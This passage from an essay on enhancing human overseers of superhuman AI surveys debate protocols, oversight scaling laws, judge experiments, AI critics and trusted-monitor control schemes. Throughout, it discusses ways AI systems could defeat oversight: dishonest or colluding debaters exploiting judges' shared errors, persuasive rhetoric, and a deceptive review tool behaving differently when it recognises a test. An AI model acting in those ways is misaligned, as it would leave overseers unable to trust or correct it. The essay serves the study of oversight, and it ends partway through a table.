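Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that once a judge's ability passes some threshold, only the debaters' ability limits debate in practice. The judge therefore has to be competent enough to reach that threshold, but she doesn't have to get smarter every time AI does. The eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company would need to be old enough to check simple facts, and growing older after that would matter less.

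Enhancing people would add little to debate if they are already above the threshold, but a modest enhancement could make debate work if they are slightly below it. Irving and colleagues consider it an open question whether people are above the threshold, and give several reasons why people might fall below it.

People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In a 1997 study, Keith Stanovich and Richard West could partly predict this bias from people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Enhancement might therefore reduce belief bias, though the tendency to favour one's own side seems to have little to do with intelligence. Cheaper remedies could be tried first, such as training judges, giving them better instructions or choosing those who do best on tests.

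In a long debate, a judge might be able to follow any three statements in a row but not keep a hundred in memory together. In theory she doesn't need to, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move follows the rules and then counting the score. Real arguments may be harder to check piece by piece, and a judge with a better working memory could follow more of the pieces at once.

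The most serious difficulty is concepts the judge doesn't have. Sometimes she can manage without them. If both debaters agree that all left adjoints are unique and that a certain object is a left adjoint, she can conclude that the object is unique without knowing what a left adjoint is. But much human reasoning can't be reduced to rules like this. Someone who knew nothing about probability could hardly judge an argument that depended on it. Irving and colleagues think advanced AI systems might rely on methods just as unfamiliar to everyone alive today.

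In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes this worry further by imagining people who serve ants. The people learn to identify a fungus that is destroying the colonies, but they can't explain infectious disease to an ant. If the ants allow only actions they recognise, such as leading an infected ant away, the people aren't allowed to use an antifungal, and many colonies die. Similarly, human overseers might have to choose between forbidding an AI system's best ideas and approving actions they don't understand.

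Conitzer assumes that people are not enhanced. An enhanced overseer could learn more concepts, and so could safely approve more of what an AI system proposed. But if the system were as far above people as people are above ants, raising her intelligence to 7 standard deviations above the mean would probably close very little of the gap.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge is perfectly competent, because the honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime but doesn't reveal any of its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't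 tell which, so he loses if the rules require him to identify it.

Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had arisen in practical experiments. A more intelligent human judge would help little, because the flaw is too hard even for the AI debaters to find. Such a judge might become suspicious of arguments with a million parts, but unenhanced people can write that suspicion into the rules.

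*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) first reduced the number of steps the honest debater might have to simulate from exponential, in the original theory, to polynomial. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

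Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each of these is true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim.

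If Bob suspects a flaw but can't find it, he can now give low probabilities to many of the claims. Alice then has to show that a particular estimate is mistaken, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she does.

With this protection, however, an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. The protocol rejects true arguments that are too unstable because it can't distinguish them from false ones. A proof that fails if any one of its thousand steps is wrong is an extreme example. The argument that a particular AI design is safe might have the same form, and then the judge would have to reject it however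 intelligent she was.

An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and corrected the error.

### How many judgements debate needs

Human time is scarce, so theorists have also worked out how much of a debate the judge has to examine. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use a method called cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has *m* elementary steps, the number of bits she has to read is at most:

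log₂(*m*) + 3

For a billion steps this comes to about 33 bits. She uses thirty of them to find where Bob is pointing, and the other three are the values she has to compare. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put it at around 20 bits for a question a million bits long.

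A judge who compares three bits with a fixed rule needs almost no intelligence. But the result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to find the wrong step, and an obfuscated argument prevents him from finding it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example, Alice supports a claim by saying that most of the published research agrees with it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 agree. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 agree, so she has miscounted at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her, even if he doesn't know which ones she miscounted.

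If Alice had said that only 50 papers agreed, a single false one would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rules, Alice therefore loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written here as *s*. It is 4 in the example with a two-thirds majority. If Alice is lying, Bob has at least a 1/*s* chance of picking a false claim each time she splits one. After *d* levels of splitting, his chance of catching her is at least:

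(1/*s*)ᵈ

With *s* = 4 and three levels, each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, so 191 separate debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. That would take 191 human judgements, one per debate, while checking everything would take 99³, or nearly a million.

A smarter judge could save work here. If she could settle larger claims directly, the debaters could stop splitting them sooner:

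| Levels of splitting | Judgements for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 191 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 1 | 11 |

The number of judgements falls to about a quarter for each level she makes unnecessary. But enhancement would not change *s*, which depends on the argument, not the judge. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the debaters can ask for the judge's verdicts but can't use any knowledge of how she reaches them.

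### Errors that a debater can exploit

All these calculations assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. Occasional random mistakes are easy to correct by majority vote. If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. Errors that the judges share don't cancel out, and a dishonest debater could exploit them by steering each debate towards a question that they all get wrong. A 2026 analysis by Voudouris and colleagues shows that systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win, and suggests that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites this analysis, though its own trials mostly favoured debate when the judges were human.

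The jury's members would need to make different mistakes. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), shared errors can make a panel of nine AI judges worth only about two independent ones, and the established ways of combining their votes don't close the gap. From those numbers, the formula for correlated judges gives a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

Enhancing a judge would help less if the debaters knew her weaknesses. Suppose enhancement reduced the share of simple questions she gets wrong from 20% to 2%. She would make a tenth as many mistakes if the debaters didn't know her weaknesses, but the improvement might make little difference if a debater could steer every debate towards the remaining 2%. Several enhanced judges with different backgrounds would be harder to exploit than one, unless the same enhancement gave them all the same blind spots.

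The debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. The theorems rule this out by assuming each debater tries only to win. A smarter judge might notice some collusion, but no result in the theory shows how much smarter she would have to be.

### Putting overseers and AI systems on one scale

Complexity theory shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't say how much more often a somewhat more capable overseer would succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to estimate this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and the system it oversees, called Houdini. They give each player an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess federations use. If *E*_G is the Guard's rating for the game and *E*_H is Houdini's, then:

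chance that oversight succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds about 9% of the time, and one 400 points ahead about 91%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill depends on general ability *g* in three phases. Below some level *g*₁, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter, so skill is flat. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, it rises in a straight line:

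skill = skill at *g*₁ + *α* × (*g* − *g*₁)

Here *α* is the number of points of skill a player gains per point of general ability. Above *g*₂ skill is flat again, because the player has nothing left to learn. This pattern appeared in an experiment where language models wrote programs for a simple counting game. Once a model had found the perfect strategy, greater general ability gave no further benefit.

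The slope *α* largely determines how much enhancement could help. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50% chance of success and gains 200 points of general ability. If *α* is 2, her oversight skill rises by 400 points and she succeeds 91% of the time. If *α* is 0.25, it rises by only 50 points and she succeeds 57% of the time, and on either flat part of the curve it doesn't rise at all.

To measure the slopes, Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play both roles in four games. For general ability they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI system were 400 points above the overseer:

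| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen system's skill | Success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Role-played attempt to contain an AI system | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

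Debate's success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The slopes are more encouraging for debate, mafia and the containment game, where general ability helped the overseer more than the system being overseen. In finding backdoors, it helped the system more, so enhancement would probably help much less there.

The tested models spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated beyond any gap Engels and colleagues observed. The models date from early 2025 or before and played their roles because they were prompted to. All the overseers were AI models, so the slopes for people could be quite different.

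### Nested oversight

The success rates in the table allow for nested oversight, in which each overseen system, once trusted, oversees the next stronger one. A person might oversee a slightly stronger AI system, which then oversees one stronger still. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed:

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

More steps make each one easier but add another place to fail, so there is a best number of steps. If the slopes are both 1, the steps are equal, and the overseer's role brings an advantage of *A* points over a gap of *D* points, the formula becomes:

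chance of success = [1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*) ÷ 400)]⁻ⁿ

Suppose the AI system is 400 points ahead in general ability and the overseer's role is worth 400 points, perhaps because she can choose what to inspect. In a single step, the advantage cancels the gap and she succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points each, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time. Three equal steps would lower the chain's success rate to 56%.

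If enhancement raised the first overseer by 200 points, she could oversee the AI system in one step with a 76% chance of success, which is better than any longer chain. In this example, that is 18 percentage points above the best result without enhancement. If the AI system then also improved by 200 points, her best chance would fall back to 58%.

The benefit shrinks as the gap grows:

| Gap | Best chance with the original overseer | Best chance if she gains 200 points |
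| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 points | 58% (2 steps) | 76% (1 step) |
| 800 points | 33% (4 steps) | 44% (3 steps) |
| 1,600 points | 11% (8 steps) | 15% (7 steps) |

In each row, the smarter overseer makes one step unnecessary, which raises the chance of success by about a third. She doesn't improve the later steps, where AI systems oversee one another. If the overseer's role brought no advantage, nested oversight wouldn't help. She would then succeed in a single step 9% of the time with a 400-point gap, or 24% of the time after gaining 200 points.

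Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to pass such a test repeatedly and a single failure means losing control permanently. With a 58% chance of success each year, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after about 1.3 years. With a 76% chance, that would take about 2.5 years. Enhancement roughly doubles the time, but neither figure is acceptable. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that limits serious core damage to less than once in 10,000 years.

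The example also treats the steps as independent. If a flaw in one system made it more likely to overlook the same flaw in the next, a long chain could do worse than the formula predicts. A trustworthy human at the start would then matter more, because an error there could spread to every later step.

These calculations depend on how many rating points an enhancement is worth, and no conversion from IQ to chatbot ratings exists. In the 400-point example, 3 standard deviations of extra intelligence would raise the best chance of success from 58% to 59% if they were worth 20 points, and to 85% if they were worth 300.

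## Experiments on judges of differing ability

No experiment has tested enhanced people as overseers, because no such people exist. The evidence comes from ordinary people who differ in beliefs, confidence and knowledge, and from AI judges of different strengths. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The experiments usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where no opponent points out the chatbot's mistakes.

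### Early results

The first successful experiments hid a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help.

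These studies show that debate can reveal hidden evidence. But someone overseeing superhuman AI might have all the evidence and still not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a situation closer to that one, using AI judges, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone.

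### People as judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and asked them about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject.

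Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but made people more confident. The benefit of debate also seemed to carry over to related questions, which a separate group answered correctly 58.4% of the time.

However, 57.6% is low for a question with two possible answers. The percentages imply that about 92 people were in this condition, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the range includes the 50% expected from guessing. Debate corrected more beliefs than it made wrong, but it didn't make these judges reliable.

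Among people who had read a debate, those at least 75% confident in their verdicts were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. So an institution could act on the confident verdicts and check the others further.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, recruiting 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and could question the AI systems, which had access to reference sources.

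| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but advice from a single consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 61% of sceptical judgements stayed correct, compared with 40% of mainstream ones. Sceptics may have been less willing to trust the consultant. If so, an overseer's attitude could matter as much as her ability, and raising her intelligence would not necessarily change that attitude.

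### Slanted arguments

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's habits. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading two AI systems argue about it. Both debaters worked from the same facts and could not invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

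- planting an idea early so that it would colour what followed
- using logical fallacies
- adding professional-sounding jargon
- making the arguments longer

This rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The right and wrong sides used it equally often, so the shift was unrelated to which side was right. No single technique had a statistically clear effect. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so unselected rhetoric would probably do less. But they instructed the debaters rather than training them to win, and Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which trained debaters learned to exploit an AI judge.

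Speaking order mattered more than rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers used each order equally often, so overall accuracy was only about 52%. Showing each order to half the judges on a panel would largely cancel this bias without anyone having to be smarter.

Some people resisted the rhetoric. The 30% who could identify the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Enhancement might make people better at spotting slant and focusing on physical evidence, but so might training or a checklist. Liu and colleagues asked participants about their education and experience with debates but did not give them an intelligence test.

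### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also reanalysed verdicts that people had given separately, combining them into group decisions. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time after the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, the best result of any method the study tried with human judges. The individuals in this data were right about 61% of the time, so weighted voting added only about four points.

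Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. Adding two AI models to the discussion did not significantly help either.

A panel's potential depends on how often its members are right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote gives these results:

| One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
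| 45% | 43% | 38% |
| 57.6% | 61% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |

Enhancement would have to raise a judge's accuracy from 57.6% to 68% to match a panel of nine ordinary judges, who are available now. Real panels would gain less because people make some of the same errors. When most people are wrong about a question, as in the first row, adding judges makes the result worse. Enhancement could help most on these questions, if smarter judges avoided the errors the others made.

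AI panels did poorly unless their members differed. Seven judges did no better than three. In panels of three copies of one model, judges who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In mixed panels of three, lone judges abandoned right answers 19% of the time and corrected wrong ones 26% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges had different personas as well as different models, so the study can't show which kind of variety helped.

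### Stronger and weaker AI judges

AI judges are easier to sort by ability because researchers can measure how often each one solves the problems alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it, while a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

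For three of the five pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The other two pairs gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions:

1. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
2. The judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

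One unsuccessful judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It could solve 59% of the programming problems alone, whereas Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of its puzzles and still gained 14 points from debate. The tasks were different, but general problem-solving ability clearly wasn't enough to make a good judge.

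In the successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic. A judge who checks claims can therefore do almost as well as a better critic, but she has less to gain the closer she already is to the critic's level. Five pairs is a small sample, and the two unsuccessful pairs met neither condition, so it is unclear which condition matters more.

#### Collaboration instead of debate

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI consultants try to settle their disagreements on 620 expert-level questions. The consultants had given different answers to each question, and one of them was right. In each round, both consultants identified the main point in dispute and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds, and a weaker model gave the final verdict.

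Judges were right 62.1% of the time with collaboration and 49.2% with debate, which is about as often as if they had picked one of the two consultants at random. The advantage depended on the judge's ability. In a comparison using one pair of consultants, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for judges at the two stronger levels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a conflict that only confuses weaker ones.

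This result is less encouraging for oversight than it looks. When the consultants agreed, the main judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so in those cases it provided almost no independent check. Always trusting the better consultant in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration achieved. The method also assumes that the consultants are broadly honest, since two consultants trying to mislead the judge could agree on a false answer.

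#### How strong a judge needs to be

Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study roughly fit this pattern. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy also fell for Claude Sonnet 4, which was closer to the debaters in ability, from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

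So a judge probably has to reach a threshold of ability to benefit from debate, as Irving and colleagues inferred from theory, but gains little from it once she is as capable as the debaters. Only the threshold would matter for people overseeing superhuman AI, because the debaters would be more capable than they are. Carro and colleagues' human judges benefited from debate, which suggests that people are already above the threshold for short arguments about facts, but judging proofs or AI designs could require much more ability.

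### AI against champion debaters

Overseers also have to resist persuasion when no opponent is present. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes.

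The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did. It led by 4.1 points after 43 of the debaters practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person out of a possible £1, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

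The study tested champion debaters as rival persuaders to the AI, so it doesn't show that AI could talk one into a false belief. Its evidence about better-informed listeners is limited. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

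The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Overseers could impose a similar limit today, which would be much easier than making themselves harder to persuade. But some explanations can't be made short, so an enhanced overseer who could absorb more might be able to allow longer arguments.

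The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would not help an overseer who had to approve or reject a system the same day.

### What the short tasks leave out

Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged 11 minutes, and Liu and colleagues expected theirs to take 15. Judging a safety argument for a new AI system could take weeks and require the overseer to learn unfamiliar concepts. Intelligence might matter much more in that work than in choosing between two suspects, so these experiments could underestimate what enhancement would add.

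These experiments could also overestimate how well enhanced humans would oversee superhuman AI. The AI debaters in the human studies were not superhuman, and researchers knew the right answers. A judge who can keep up with Claude Opus 4.5 on a question about mirror life may fail to keep up with a system far more capable than she is. Experiments with AI judges are an uncertain guide to human performance, because larger and smaller models differ in training as well as ability, and neither makes the same mistakes as a person.

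### An experiment with tested judges

Researchers could learn more by sorting human judges according to tested intelligence. A good experiment would need several features that existing studies lack:

1. Participants take a supervised intelligence test, along with separate tests of open-mindedness and knowledge of the subjects. The groups range from average to at least 3 standard deviations (SD) above the mean.
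2. They judge difficult questions with known answers, such as whether a long proof contains an error. Each question takes hours, and few participants could answer it unaided.
3. Researchers randomly assign them to work alone, with a consultant or with a debate.
4. The debaters train to win, and their strength varies from weaker than the judges to much stronger.
5. Panels of average judges work on the same questions for the same total number of hours as the most intelligent individuals.

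The experiment would need many judgements. Reliably distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% takes about 350 judgements in each group, and distinguishing 65% from 70% takes about 1,400. Carro and colleagues' main debate condition had about 92.

The most important result would be how steeply judges' accuracy rises with their intelligence. Engels and colleagues estimated similar slopes for AI models. If accuracy rose steeply even against the strongest debaters, enhancement would look promising. If it rose only against weak debaters, enhanced overseers would have little advantage against superhuman AI. If it rose with a consultant but not in a debate, a good debate method could largely replace extra intelligence. If panels of average judges matched the best individuals, institutions could get the same benefit by hiring more people.

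Such a study could not fully settle the question. More intelligent people tend to have had more education, so some of their advantage might come from their education. Very few participants would be above +4 SD, and any prediction for someone at +7 SD would still be an extrapolation.

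## Using AI tools to strengthen human overseers

In debates and consultancies, AI systems try to persuade the judge. An overseer could also have AI systems working for her. They could summarise a long document, search it for errors, criticise its reasoning and explain the parts she doesn't follow, so that she could reach a verdict she couldn't reach alone. If such tools worked well enough, they could provide much of what people hope to get from enhancement, and decades sooner.

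### Reviewing code with an AI critic

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faulty code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew which bugs to look for. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

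CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When human reviewers started from its comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. The resulting reviews caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer invented ones.

In one example, a program should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name; "/safedir2/secret.txt" would pass the check. A programmer can confirm this in a minute, even if she would never have noticed it herself.

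Suppose this code is part of a 5,000-line change by an AI agent, and a reviewer has one afternoon to approve or reject it. At 300 lines an hour, reading everything would take her about 17 hours, so she uses an AI critic:

| What the tool does | What she can check | What she takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarises the change | Whether the summary fits the files she opens | That it omits nothing important |
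| Selects the 500 riskiest lines | Those 500 lines | That the other 4,500 are harmless |
| Reports the fault in the path check | That "/safedir2/secret.txt" gets through | That there are no other serious faults |
| Explains an unfamiliar piece of software | A few points, using the manual | The rest of the explanation |
| Writes and runs tests | That the tests pass | That they cover the important cases |

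She can reject the change once she confirms a single fault, whether or not she trusts the tool, but to approve it she has to trust everything in the right-hand column.

### The circularity objection

Oversight is meant to establish whether people can trust an AI system. If an overseer can't check the AI tool she uses, she can trust the verdict only by assuming that an AI system is trustworthy, which is what oversight was supposed to establish.

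AI tools already help people oversee AI-written code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI agents write more code than people can thoroughly check, and they propose automated review as part of the solution. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reports that an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. The reviewer and the code-writing system are part of the same model.

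Over 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's code reviewer are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Neither figure measures how many faults it misses. OpenAI designed it to avoid false alarms, even if it misses some faults as a result. This helps to keep developers' trust, but a review with no comments is then weaker evidence that the code is safe. Trębacz identifies developers' over-reliance on the reviewer as a new risk.

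An overseer can check how reliable a tool is by testing it on faults she has planted. If it finds all *n* of them, she can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 3/*n* of such faults. Finding 300 out of 300 would put the miss rate below 1%. But this applies only to faults like the ones she planted, and she can't plant faults she can't think of. A deceptive tool might also recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

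The objection therefore applies most strongly to work far beyond the overseer's understanding. Carlsmith favours using AI to help people evaluate research, but finds it hard to see how such methods would let average crowd workers judge new work in string theory. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this circularity.

### Weaker models that people already trust

An overseer could use an older model that has a long track record and seems too weak to deceive them. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested a version of this in *AI Control* (2023). GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious GPT-4's code looked, and people reviewed the most suspicious code.

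Using a tool that people can trust for reasons independent of the stronger system is a good way to address worries about the tool's motives. But even an honest tool may be unable to detect problems, and it will miss more of them as the system it checks improves.

A weaker model can help train a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, to 3.3 points above that of the smaller models. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models had differed most. The study used ordinary language tasks and fairly small models, so the result may not hold for work that no person can check.

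### Proofs and tests

Programs can check some of an AI system's output. A proof assistant, for example, checks a formal proof step by step. However long the proof is, the overseer doesn't have to follow it or trust the AI system that wrote it. She only has to understand the statement it proves and trust the checking program, which can be small enough for many people to examine.

That statement may be wrong. An AI system could validly prove that the program in the earlier example opens only files whose path starts with "/safedir", but the program would still be insecure. In *The Verification Horizon*, Vaughan (2026) describes a paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team argues that checking whether code does what someone intended has become harder than producing the code. Alignment has a severe form of this problem because nobody knows how to define it formally.

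Proofs therefore avoid this circularity only for questions that people can state precisely. Carlsmith's plan to automate the most easily checked alignment research first could help with other questions, because this early work would include experiments on how to improve oversight.

Running the code is another mechanical check. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one vote on panels of AI judges with the result of tests on the code. When a single vote decided the outcome, accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points. In other cases it didn't change, because one vote can't overturn a larger majority. If every judge misses the same bug, a test helps only if a failure can block approval regardless of the vote.

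### Several independent models

An overseer could also have models from different companies check one another's work. A single dishonest or mistaken model would then be less dangerous, as long as the others didn't make the same mistake.

Models with high accuracy agree often by chance, so researchers have to allow for this when they measure shared mistakes. If two models agree on a share *a* of questions, and would agree on a share *c* if their errors were independent, a simple measure is:

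similarity = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a version that also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Nine AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored ten points higher when the same questions had fixed answers. The researchers warn that people may rely more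 on AI oversight just as models' blind spots become more alike. Their findings are correlational, and they didn't test long written answers.

Other studies agree that models share mistakes, although they measure them differently:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models again shared more errors.
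- Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. They used the structure of the models' writing to estimate how different they were. The most different pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though from other research.

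AI models can be wrong even when they all agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine AI judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those 319. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the items asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people.

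For an overseer who uses two critics, the main danger is that both miss the same fault. If each misses a share *p* of serious faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation between misses | Faults both critics miss, if each misses 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
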